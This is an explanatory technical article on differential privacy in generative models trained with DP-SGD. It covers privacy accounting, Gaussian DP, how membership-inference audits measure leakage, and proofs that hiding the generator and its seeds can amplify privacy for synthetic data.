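# Privacy amplification in generative models trained with DP-SGD: what theory predicts and what experiments show

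## How DP-SGD trains a generative model, and what privacy amplification means

A generative model is a program fitted to a set of examples, such as images, table rows or passages of text, to produce new examples that resemble them. These new examples are called synthetic data. Hospitals and banks hold records that they cannot freely share, and synthetic records with the same statistical patterns could replace them in research, software testing or the training of other models.

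Generative models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them as near-copies. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey written mostly at Google, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. The remedy they describe is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Neural networks are usually given this protection by training them with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced for deep learning in 2016. DP-SGD modifies ordinary training by capping each record's influence on each update and adding random noise.

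Privacy accounting then calculates a guaranteed upper limit on leakage from the amount of noise and the length of training. The limit holds even against an attacker who sees nearly everything that happens during training. Real attackers usually see much less, perhaps only a file of synthetic records, so a lower limit may apply. When this improvement can be proven, it is called privacy amplification.

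### The guarantee

The underlying idea is older than machine learning. *Generating Synthetic Data with Formal Privacy Guarantees* (Schlegel, Bharath and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that social scientists developed for asking people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done the thing answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not answers "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has done it, which is weak evidence about any individual, but a researcher with enough answers can still estimate how common the behaviour is.

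DP extends this cap on the ratio from one answer to any computation on a dataset. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) caps the ratio of the two probabilities, and delta (δ) allows a small exception to the cap. The coin survey has an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1, and a delta of zero. DP-SGD needs a delta above zero, which practitioners usually set a little below 1 divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an epsilon below 10 reasonable and an epsilon below 1 a strong guarantee.

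A pair of tiny datasets makes the definition concrete. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, use these two in an experiment:

- D contains (1,1,1), (0,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,0,0).
- D′ contains (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (0,0,0) and (0,0,0).

The attacker knows both lists, sees the output of M and must decide which list was the input. Suppose M trains a generator and publishes a thousand synthetic records. A faithful generator trained without noise would produce (1,1,1) about a quarter of the time from D and half the time from D′, so the attacker would almost always be right. DP requires enough noise that no strategy can distinguish the two cases better than epsilon and delta allow. A membership inference attack tries to determine from the output whether a particular record was in the training data.

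*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) treats this decision as a statistical test. If the attacker has a false-alarm probability of α, (ε, δ)-DP limits the probability of a correct detection to e^ε·α + δ. Ignoring delta, an epsilon of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent limit the detection rate to about 14 percent. With an epsilon of 8, the bound at the same false-alarm rate exceeds 100 percent, so it places no limit on detection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the bound is still about 30 percent. An epsilon within the customary range can therefore give a rather weak theoretical guarantee, which is one reason researchers want to know whether the true leakage is lower.

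The number also depends on what counts as a neighbour. Some studies compare datasets that differ by the presence or absence of one record (add-or-remove), and others compare datasets in which one record is replaced by another (replace-one), as in the pair above. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so Ponomareva and colleagues treat a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same epsilon. They also warn that a "record" need not be a person. If one customer's bank account number appears in twenty chats and the guarantee protects single chats, a model may still memorise the account number. Protecting all of a user's data as one unit covers this case but requires more noise or a larger dataset.

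### One step of DP-SGD

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a record. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a random batch of records, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

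Take a private version with six records and a model of two parameters, both currently equal to 1. Each record enters the batch with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This is Poisson sampling, and under it the batch holds three records on average, though the actual number varies. Say that records A, B and C come up. The computer works out a separate gradient for each:

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping to length 1 |
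|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

Clipping scales any gradient longer than a threshold C, here 1, down to length C and leaves the others unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, −0.2). DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, a typical draw might be (−0.5, 0.9), which changes the sum to (0.7, 0.7). Dividing by the expected batch size of three gives about (0.23, 0.23). With a learning rate of 0.3, the step lowers each parameter by 0.07, to 0.93.

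We can see the protection by comparing this step with the same step on a neighbouring dataset. Without record A, the sum before noise would have been (0.6, −1.0), which differs from the actual sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Adding or removing any record, however extreme, moves the sum by at most C, and the noise is on the same scale. Replacing A with a record whose clipped gradient is (−0.6, −0.8) would move the sum by a distance of 2, which is why the two neighbour definitions differ by a factor of two.

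In this toy batch the noise outweighs the signal. The noise does not grow with the batch, so its effect on the average would be a thousand times smaller with three thousand records instead of three. DP-SGD therefore works best with very large batches. The method is also slow because most software for training networks gives no easy access to the gradients of single records. Ponomareva and colleagues identify clipping as its slowest part.

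### Where the step enters each kind of generator

DP-SGD has to cover every part of a generator that learns directly from real records, and which parts those are depends on the design.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses a record into a distribution over short vectors, and a decoder, which turns a vector drawn from that distribution back into a record. The loss has one term that penalises poor reconstruction and another that keeps the distribution close to a standard Gaussian. Real records pass through both halves, so DP-SGD trains the whole network. After training, the curator (the organisation that holds the data) needs only the decoder. The curator draws a random vector, called the seed, and the decoder turns it into a synthetic record. The VAEs in Pierquin and colleagues' 2026 experiment are very small, with two layers, seeds of 4 to 128 numbers and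 synthetic records of three numbers.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but only the discriminator handles real data. The generator turns seeds into fake records, and the discriminator receives both real and fake records and scores how real each one looks. The two networks train against each other. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) explains that DP-SGD applies only to the discriminator. The generator improves only through gradients from the already private discriminator, so its updates don't increase epsilon. The epsilon of a private GAN therefore describes the discriminator's training, although the curator normally wants to publish only the generator or its output.

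Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the computer adds Gaussian noise to a real image, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the curator starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. This noise is part of the model's design and is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds for privacy when training the denoiser. Using a single noise level per image makes the gradient erratic, so the private version, proposed by Dockhorn and colleagues, evaluates the loss on each image at K different noise levels and averages the results. This gives one gradient per image, which is then clipped to keep the image's influence within C regardless of K. The extra evaluations therefore increase computing time without weakening the privacy guarantee.

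A developer can pre-train a language model from scratch with DP-SGD, or take a model already trained on public text and use DP-SGD to fine-tune it on private text. Ponomareva and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the method that gives the best synthetic text when the private dataset is large enough, which they put at tens of thousands of users or more. With fine-tuning, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning text, not the original training text. The developer also has to decide whether one record is a paragraph, a document or everything a user has written. A language model's randomness comes from drawing each successive word from the probabilities the model assigns, rather than from a seed vector as in a VAE or a GAN.

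### Adding up the steps

A single noisy step reveals little about any record, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the leaks accumulate. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons and deltas of all the steps, which gives a valid but very loose bound.

Gaussian DP describes privacy more cleanly, with a single parameter μ. Dong and colleagues define an algorithm as μ-Gaussian DP if using its output to tell two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as using one draw to tell whether a Gaussian with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. They suggest that μ = 0.5 is reasonably private and μ = 1 is borderline. An attacker can keep the false alarm and missed detection rates to 7 percent each at μ = 3 and to about 0.1 percent each at μ = 6, which leaves almost no protection.

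One full-batch step, in which every record takes part, fits the definition exactly. Adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. In units of the noise the shift is at most 1/σ, so the step is 1/σ-Gaussian DP, as *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) sets out. Over T steps, the attacker in effect has T noisy measurements, each with a shift of up to 1/σ. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so only the total length of the combined shift matters, and by Pythagoras that length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

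μ = √T / σ when a record is added or removed, and μ = 2√T / σ when a record is replaced.

The rule still holds when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training. Refinements such as momentum do not change it, because they only process gradients that already contain noise. Papers define σ differently, however. Dong and colleagues, who define neighboring datasets by replacing one record, include the factor of two in the noise itself, so a multiplier of 1 in their notation corresponds to 2 in the notation used here.

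With 100 full-batch steps and σ = 20, mu is 0.5 for adding or removing a record and 1 for replacing one. An exact formula from Dong and colleagues converts mu into epsilon and delta:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, a mu of 0.5 gives an epsilon of 2.0 and a mu of 1 gives 4.4. The small VAEs of Pierquin and colleagues sit at the other extreme. They ran for 50 full-batch passes with σ = 1, and their two datasets differ by a replacement, so mu is 2√50, or about 14. A guarantee that loose would permit an attacker to be wrong less than once in a trillion attempts. Any privacy that such a model shows in practice has to come from somewhere other than the guarantee.

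The conversion also shows that epsilon depends on the chosen delta. The same mechanism, with a mu of 1, has an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and of 6.2 at a delta of 10⁻⁹. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) objects that whoever reports the guarantee can therefore pick a delta that makes epsilon look small. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show how much information is lost by reporting a single pair of epsilon and delta. They took a published image classifier that had trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and a third of the data in each batch. Its full guarantee limits an attacker with a 10 percent false-alarm rate to detecting 61 percent of members. Its epsilon at a delta of 10⁻⁵ implies only that the detection rate stays below 99.95 percent. A value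 of mu, by contrast, reproduced the full guarantee almost perfectly. When theory is compared with experiment, a measured attack can therefore look far weaker than the guarantee allows simply because the guarantee was summarised badly.

When batches are random samples, as they were for that classifier, the simple square-root formula no longer applies. Developers instead use software called numerical accountants to compute the whole curve of epsilon against delta. Gomez and colleagues treat these calculations as exact for practical purposes, because attackers who can choose the entire training dataset come close to the computed limit.

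Proofs about synthetic data often use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two distributions P and Q, D_α(P, Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means differ by μ, it equals αμ²/2. An algorithm satisfies Rényi DP when the divergence between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets stays below a fixed bound.

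### From the generator to its synthetic data

The privacy guarantee described so far applies to the trained generator. A curator who publishes only synthetic records needs a guarantee for those records, and the standard one comes from the post-processing rule. This rule says that anything computed from a private algorithm's output, without using the original data again, leaks no more than the output itself.

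Let V be the parameters of a generator that DP-SGD has trained on D, and W the parameters after training on the neighbouring dataset D′. Both are random because of the noise. Let Z be the random seeds, and f_V(Z) the synthetic records that the generator with parameters V makes from them. The post-processing bound is then

D_α(f_V(Z), f_W(Z)) ≤ D_α(V, W).

An attacker who has the generator can draw seeds and produce synthetic records themselves, so receiving only the records cannot help them more than receiving the generator would.

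The bound does not depend on the number of records published, so a curator can publish ten records or ten million, and others can train further models on them, all under the generator's epsilon. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) consider the alternative of training a generator without privacy and adding noise to the records it produces. The privacy loss would then grow with every record published, and noise strong enough to protect anyone would ruin an image. They know of no successful use of that approach. They report that existing methods for DP synthetic data all train a private generator and rely on post-processing, which is why synthetic data is usually given the generator's epsilon.

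But Pierquin and colleagues point out in the same paper that nobody had established whether the bound is tight. For example, a generator with a single parameter V might turn a seed z into the record z·V. An attacker who knows z can divide the record by it to recover V, so one record leaks as much as the model. If z stays secret, a record of 6 could come from z = 2 and V = 3, z = 3 and V = 2, or many other combinations. The attacker then learns less from the record than from the generator itself, but the generator's epsilon does not account for this difference.

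### What each kind of amplification hides

Privacy amplification, as defined by Pierquin and colleagues (2025), uses the secrecy of an intermediate part of a computation to prove a stronger privacy guarantee than the computation would otherwise have. Three kinds matter for generators trained with DP-SGD, and each relies on hiding a different thing from the attacker.

Amplification by subsampling hides which records entered each batch. If each record has a 1 percent chance of being included in a batch, a given person's record is absent from about 99 steps in 100. An attacker who doesn't know which steps used the record has to look for a faint signal across all of them. The privacy gain can be large. If the image classifier in Gomez and colleagues' example had used all its data at every step, its mu would have been √2000/9.4, or about 4.8. With a third of the data per batch, mu is about 1.6,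 according to the approximation p√(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)) from *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, where p is the sampling rate.

Amplification by iteration relies on releasing only the final model and keeping its intermediate states hidden. Someone with a copy of the parameters after every step can subtract consecutive copies to recover each noisy gradient separately. The final model shows only the combined effect of all the steps, and the noise added in later steps may have obscured the traces of earlier ones.

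Amplification by synthetic data release goes further and hides the finished model as well, along with the seeds. Pierquin and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) define it as a strengthening of the post-processing bound by a factor η smaller than 1:

D_α(f_V(Z), f_W(Z)) ≤ η · D_α(V, W).

The factor η may depend on the number of synthetic records (n_syn), the dimension of the seed (d), the dimension of a record (k) and the two datasets under comparison. If η is small for one pair of datasets, an attacker trying to tell those two datasets apart learns less from the synthetic records than from the model. The improvement counts as a DP guarantee only if it holds for every neighbouring pair. The seeds must also stay secret, which they do not if a company keeps its generator on a server but lets customers choose the inputs. For linear models, Pierquin and colleagues proved in 2025 that one well-chosen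 input can then be enough to remove all the amplification.

Ordinary privacy accounting treats these three kinds of amplification differently. It already includes amplification by subsampling. The analysis by Dong and colleagues assumes that the batch lists stay secret, and so do the standard accountants when a developer enters a sampling rate. It usually leaves out amplification by iteration. Dong and colleagues define the output of training as the full sequence of parameters from the first step to the last, so the resulting epsilon holds against an attacker who has every intermediate copy of the model, whether or not the developer releases any of them. It never includes amplification from synthetic data release, because under post-processing the synthetic records simply keep the generator's epsilon.

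Suppose a generator has an epsilon of 4, but the best known attack on its synthetic records achieves a success rate that would require an epsilon of only 0.5, called the empirical epsilon. Subsampling cannot explain the gap because the 4 already accounts for it. The gap might arise because the attacker cannot see the intermediate training states or the generator. The records attacked may also not have been close to the worst case that the guarantee covers, or a better attack might have succeeded more often.

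## How measured leakage is compared with the guarantee

To measure an empirical epsilon, an auditor (the person testing the model) has an attacker repeatedly guess which of two neighbouring datasets was used for training. One round shows little, because a random guess would be right half the time. Thousands of rounds give reliable error rates, which the auditor converts into a value of epsilon and compares with the guaranteed one.

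### The distinguishing game

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, set out the game for synthetic data. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a dataset and a target record. The dataset with the target is D, and the dataset without it is D′.
2. The auditor chooses D or D′ at random, trains a generator on it with fresh noise and produces synthetic records.
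3. The attacker examines the synthetic records, or the generator itself in stronger versions of the game, and computes a score. A higher score means that the output looks more like the product of D.
4. The attacker guesses D if the score is above a threshold and D′ if it is below.

The attacker is allowed to pick the data because a DP guarantee covers every dataset and every record, and a fair test has to include the worst ones. A false positive, with rate α, is a guess of D when the auditor used D′, and a false negative, with rate β, is a guess of D′ when the auditor used D.

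The score can be as simple as the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record. A stronger attacker trains shadow models, which are generators fitted to D and D′, and then trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. This takes a lot of computing. When Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations, they trained 10,000 generators per experiment: up to 6,000 as shadow models, 2,000 to choose the threshold and 2,000 to measure the error rates.

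### From error rates to epsilon

The limit on the detection rate from the previous section, 1 − β ≤ e^ε·α + δ, also applies with the two datasets swapped. Solving both inequalities for epsilon gives the smallest value that is consistent with the attacker's success:

ε_emp = max{ ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), ln((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), 0 }.

The bars mark upper confidence limits. An auditor who sees 50 errors in 1,000 rounds cannot assume that the true rate is 5 percent, so the formula uses the highest rate that the data reasonably allow. Auditors usually calculate this limit with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. They typically allow a 2.5 percent chance of error for each of the two rates, which gives 95 percent confidence overall.

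Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 models trained on each dataset and makes 50 false positives and 400 false negatives. The upper confidence limits on the two error rates are 6.5 and 43.1 percent, and the formula gives an empirical epsilon of about 2.2, compared with 2.5 from the raw rates.

Now suppose that the attacker makes no mistakes. An attacker with a true error rate of 0.37 percent would still guess correctly 1,000 times in a row 2.5 percent of the time, so the auditor has to use 0.37 percent for both error rates. The highest epsilon the audit can give is therefore ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6. Allowing a 5 percent chance of error for each rate raises it to 5.8. Annamalai and colleagues (2024) call this ceiling the maximum auditable epsilon. It rises by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of models, and certifying an epsilon of 10 would take a perfect attack on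 about 81,000 models per side. If a generator has a guarantee of 10 and an audit of 1,000 models per side gives 5.6, the gap may come entirely from the number of models used.

Gaussian DP offers a way around this ceiling, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The auditor first calculates

μ_emp = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄)

and then converts mu to epsilon with the exact formula from the previous section. The attacker with 50 false positives and 400 false negatives now has a mu of 1.7, which corresponds to an epsilon of 8.1 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.2 before. The perfect attacker has a mu of 5.4 and an epsilon of about 36.

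These larger numbers depend on the assumption that the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives has a Gaussian shape. The general formula uses only the error rates at one threshold, while the Gaussian version uses the assumed shape to infer how well the attack would work on outputs so rare that 1,000 models would almost never produce one. The assumption is well founded for full-batch DP-SGD when the attacker sees every step, because the noise is Gaussian. It is less well founded for synthetic records, because the generator may have changed the shape.

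Auditors can also overstate leakage by trying many thresholds and reporting the best one. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated this practice on a Gaussian mechanism whose true mu they knew. Lower bounds with a nominal 95 percent confidence exceeded the true value in up to 19 percent of audits, when at most 5 percent should have. They then repeated several published audits with valid methods, such as choosing the threshold on separate data, and got bounds 5 to 93 percent lower. For one audit of an image classifier with a guarantee of 4, the average bound fell from 3.1 to 1.8. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative, but some audits that seemed to match the guarantee were less well supported than reported.

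### The ceiling on AUC

Many studies report an attack's AUC instead of an epsilon. The AUC summarises the attack's performance at all thresholds and equals the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen model trained on D a higher score than one trained on D′.

Pure ε-DP, with a delta of zero, puts a ceiling on it. At a false positive rate of α, the true positive rate can be at most e^ε·α. Swapping the datasets gives a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α). These two straight lines meet where α = 1/(1 + e^ε), at a true positive rate of p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The best possible curve therefore runs from (0, 0) to (1 − p, p) and on to (1, 1). The area under its first part is p(1 − p)/2 and the area under its second part is p(1 + p)/2, which add up to p. Hence

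AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The ceiling is 0.73 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.993 at an epsilon of 5. A delta of 10⁻⁵ barely changes these values. The same expression limits the accuracy of an attacker guessing between two equally likely cases, and *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that some ε-DP algorithms reach that limit.

But DP-SGD usually cannot reach this ceiling. For the training run in the previous section, with a mu of 1 and an epsilon of 4.4, the ceiling is 0.988, but no attack can have an AUC above Φ(μ/√2), which is 0.76. An attack with an AUC of 0.76 would therefore have achieved the maximum possible, even though comparing it with 0.988 would suggest a large gap.

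### Auditing with one training run

Few organisations can train a large generator thousands of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to play many rounds of the game in one training run. The auditor tosses a coin for each of a set of canaries to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the attacker guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and may skip the rest.

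Under pure ε-DP, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) probability of being right. An attacker is then no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than a coin with that bias is to land heads that many times in the same number of flips. If an attacker gets 800 out of 1,000 right, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that ε is at least about 1.25. Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with a guarantee of ε = 4. Their attacker saw every intermediate model, and the audit gave a lower bound of 1.8.

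Part of that shortfall is inherent in the method. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that repeated-run auditing can approach the true epsilon with enough runs and the right pair of datasets, but that one-run auditing often cannot. A single run may not produce a revealing output, and the attacker has to make many guesses, including some about records that leak little. The canaries also interfere with one another. For example, an algorithm that publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even has no privacy in the DP sense, because someone who knows which of the other canaries were included can work out whether the last one was, but an attacker who knows nothing about the others can only guess.

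Keinan and colleagues measured the effect on DP-SGD with a guarantee of 2, using an attacker who could insert gradients and see every step. The average lower bound was 0.49, and it rose to 0.62 when they packed the canaries more efficiently. An audit can therefore give a lower bound of only a quarter to a third of the guarantee even when the attacker sees every intermediate model. Newer methods give tighter bounds. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to "in" or "out".

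Chourasia, Zhao and Javaid (2025), in *One-Run Privacy Auditing for Structured Generative and Foundation Models*, adapted one-run auditing to generators of tables. Even a perfect set of in-or-out guesses about 1,000 canaries cannot certify an epsilon above 5.8, and a million canaries raise the limit only to 12.7. They therefore treat each synthetic record as an attempt to reconstruct a training record. The auditor places m audit records at random in a k-dimensional unit cube, trains the generator on them and adds up the distances from each audit record to its nearest synthetic record. If the sum is ν, then with confidence 1 − β (β here being the allowed chance of error),

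ε ≥ ln[ Γ(k/2) · (β · (mk)!)^(1/m) / (2π^(k/2) · n_syn · Γ(k) · ν^k) ],

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The bound applies to pure DP with replace-one neighbours. It grows quickly as the synthetic records get closer to the audit records: with ten of each in ten dimensions, a total distance of 1 gives an epsilon of at least 17 at 99.9 percent confidence.

Chourasia and colleagues applied the method to six generators, each trained on 100 audit records of 60 dimensions. The lower bound was 57.5 for the language-model-based Tabula, 4.4 for the variational autoencoder TVAE, and zero for the GAN-based CTGAN. CTGAN ordinarily trains without DP, so it has no guarantee. Its zero means only that its synthetic records were not unusually close to the audit records.

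### Four explanations for a low result

The true epsilon lies between the value an attack demonstrates and the value a proof guarantees. If these values are far apart, and the audit was large enough to certify a larger epsilon, the gap has at least four possible explanations.

One is amplification: hiding the intermediate states, the generator or the seeds really does reduce leakage, however clever the attack.

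The data may also have been easier to protect than the worst case. DP protects even against an attacker who knows every record but one, while practical attackers usually know much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) describes an algorithm that has no finite epsilon. Even so, an attacker who knows only a pool of candidates, half of them in the training data, can be right at most two-thirds of the time. Attacks on ordinary data can therefore have low success even when the algorithm has no DP guarantee.

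Measured leakage below the guarantee may also mean that the attack was weak. In the blog post *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines report successful attacks on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including many that the default metrics in open-source packages had classified as safe. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that discards suspicious-looking records during training. The proven epsilon stayed the same, but a broad set of standard audits now gave values near zero. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm is much more private than the theory can show or auditors need new tests. Because the filter is good at removing the kind of canary that these audits plant, the low values are weak evidence about the privacy of the records that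 remain.

Finally, the accounting may be loose for reasons unrelated to what the attacker sees. Modi and colleagues mention the slack from converting one definition of privacy into another. Another possible source is how training forms its batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) notes that no tight analysis exists for some common schemes, such as shuffling the data and working through it in order. Better mathematics could lower the guaranteed epsilon in such cases even if the attacker saw every intermediate model.

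### A design that would separate them

Comparisons between published audits are rarely conclusive because the audits differ in several ways at once. One attacker may insert gradients and inspect the model, while another inserts an ordinary record and sees only synthetic data. For this reason, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) treat what the attacker can see and what the attacker can insert as separate capabilities.

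A cleaner experiment would train many generators on a single pair of neighbouring datasets, as Pierquin and colleagues do with their small VAEs, and save the intermediate states, the final generators and the synthetic records. The auditor would then attack the same runs repeatedly, changing only how much of the saved material the attacker receives.

The attacker would start with all the access that the privacy accounting assumes. If the empirical epsilon comes close to the guarantee, the accounting is tight, the dataset pair is near the worst case and the attack is strong. Otherwise, at least one of these conditions fails, and the auditor has to fix that first. The attacker would then receive only the final generator, and later only the synthetic records. Since the data, training and accounting stay the same, any fall in measured leakage must come from either the missing information or a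 weaker attack.

Lower measured leakage may reflect a weaker attack, and this is hard to rule out. The best possible attack ranks outputs by how much more likely they are under one dataset than under the other. An attacker who sees every step of full-batch training can calculate this ratio exactly, but one who sees only synthetic records has to estimate it from shadow models. The auditor should therefore check that more shadow models or a different classifier would not improve the result. The comparison should also use AUC or the full set of error rates, because two perfect attacks on 1,000 models per side would both give a lower bound on epsilon of 5.6, even if leakage were far greater in one case.

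If an audit finds less leakage from synthetic records than from the generator's parameters, that result applies only to the pair of datasets tested. The pair that leaks the most through the parameters may not be the pair that leaks the most through the synthetic records, so the auditor would have to search for the worst pair again at each level of access. No finite search can cover every pair, and even a near-optimal attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so an upper bound on what synthetic records reveal requires a proof.

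## Proofs that hiding the generator reduces leakage

Proving an upper bound on what synthetic records reveal requires analysing their distribution, which is intractable for a neural generator. In 2025, Pierquin and colleagues therefore started with a simpler model, linear regression. They proved that hiding the generator can reduce leakage when it releases few records. Their 2026 paper extends the result to an unlimited number of records, under an extra condition on the size of the model's parameters.

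### The linear generator

The generator in both papers is a matrix V with d rows and k columns. The curator draws a seed z, a row of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and publishes the product zV, a record of k numbers. Each additional record uses a new seed but the same V.

The privacy comes from output perturbation, which is simpler than DP-SGD. The curator trains the model without noise, obtaining a matrix v from the dataset D or w from the neighbouring dataset D′, and then adds independent Gaussian noise once to every entry. Let Δ be the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of v and w, with all distances measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. Telling the two noisy models apart is then equivalent to telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by Δ. The model's mu for this pair is therefore Δ, and its Rényi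 divergence of order α is αΔ²/2. By post-processing, the same values are upper bounds for the synthetic records.

### When the attacker chooses the seed

Suppose the curator keeps V secret but lets the attacker pick z. Take d = 2 and k = 1, and let w − v be (0.6, 0.8), a shift of length 1. If the attacker submits the seed (0.6, 0.8), the two possible records differ on average by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The noise in the record has standard deviation 1, because the seed has length 1. The attacker therefore faces the same test as someone who holds the whole model, with a mu of 1. The attacker in the DP game knows both datasets, so they can calculate which seed to use and avoid one like (0.8, −0.6), which would produce no difference on average.

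When a record has several numbers, the shift is a matrix, and one seed reveals only the part of it that lies in that seed's direction. If the shift is spread evenly over three directions, the seed that leaks most gives a mu of only Δ/√3. This doesn't improve the guarantee, which has to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets. Pierquin and colleagues proved that for any seed there is a pair whose shift lies entirely in that seed's direction. They built the pair from datasets whose inputs all lie on one line. They call these datasets pathological and note that realistic data may leak less.

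Their result for noisy gradient descent is stronger. It covers full-batch training run until convergence, with neighbouring datasets that differ in one label. For every such pair, the attacker can find a seed that makes one synthetic record as revealing as the final model, because changing one label always shifts the parameters in a single direction of seed space. The result doesn't rule out a privacy gain from hiding the intermediate training states, because it compares the record only with the final model.

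An attacker who chooses the seed can learn much more from one record than an attacker who only knows it. If the curator draws the seed at random and publishes it beside a scalar record, the seed is usually almost perpendicular to the shift, and the squared difference between the two possible records averages only Δ²/d. One such record leaks little, but d of them give the attacker d equations in d unknowns, enough to solve for V. Keeping random seeds secret therefore matters most when the curator releases many records.

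### One record from a hidden seed

With a hidden random seed, a scalar synthetic record is the sum of d products, each a seed entry times a parameter. Its mean is zero for any parameters V, because the seed entries are equally likely to be positive or negative. Replacing a training record can therefore change only how widely the synthetic record varies, not its mean.

For large d, the sum is close to a Gaussian with variance d + ‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose d = 128, ‖v‖ = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and the distance between v and w is 1. An attacker with the model has a mu of 1 and can reach an AUC of 0.76. An attacker with one record has to distinguish a variance of 129 from a variance of 132, so the best possible AUC is about 0.504.

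Pierquin and colleagues calculated the largest Rényi divergence between two such Gaussians for a given Δ. It occurs when ‖v‖ is near √d, and for large d it is approximately

αΔ²/(4d), which is 1/(2d) of the model's αΔ²/2.

With d = 128 the record would leak about 0.4 percent as much as the model, by this measure. For n_syn records of k numbers each, the same approach gives a fraction of at most about

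k · n_syn / (2(d − k)).

Ten records of three numbers each would leak up to 12 percent as much as the model, and the estimate reaches 100 percent at about 83 records. Beyond that, the post-processing bound is tighter. By this calculation, each extra record adds to the privacy loss, much as it would if the curator had added noise to each record separately, until the loss equals that of the model.

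These fractions describe the Gaussians that the records approach as d grows, and are not proven bounds on the records themselves. Rényi divergence depends heavily on rare outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than under the other, and two distributions can agree closely overall but still differ in those rare outputs.

The proven result is that, for one scalar record, an attacker's best trade-off between false positives and false negatives differs from the Gaussian trade-off by order C/d, where C is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. For several records the difference is larger, of order k√(n_syn/(d − k)). At false-positive rates smaller than this difference, only the post-processing bound still applies. Pierquin and colleagues converted the proven trade-offs into Rényi divergences numerically, setting an unknown constant to 1. The results suggested that leakage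 falls roughly as 1/d for one record when Δ is below 1, and as 1/√d for ten scalar records. Because the constant was a guess, these curves show how fast leakage falls much more reliably than how large it is.

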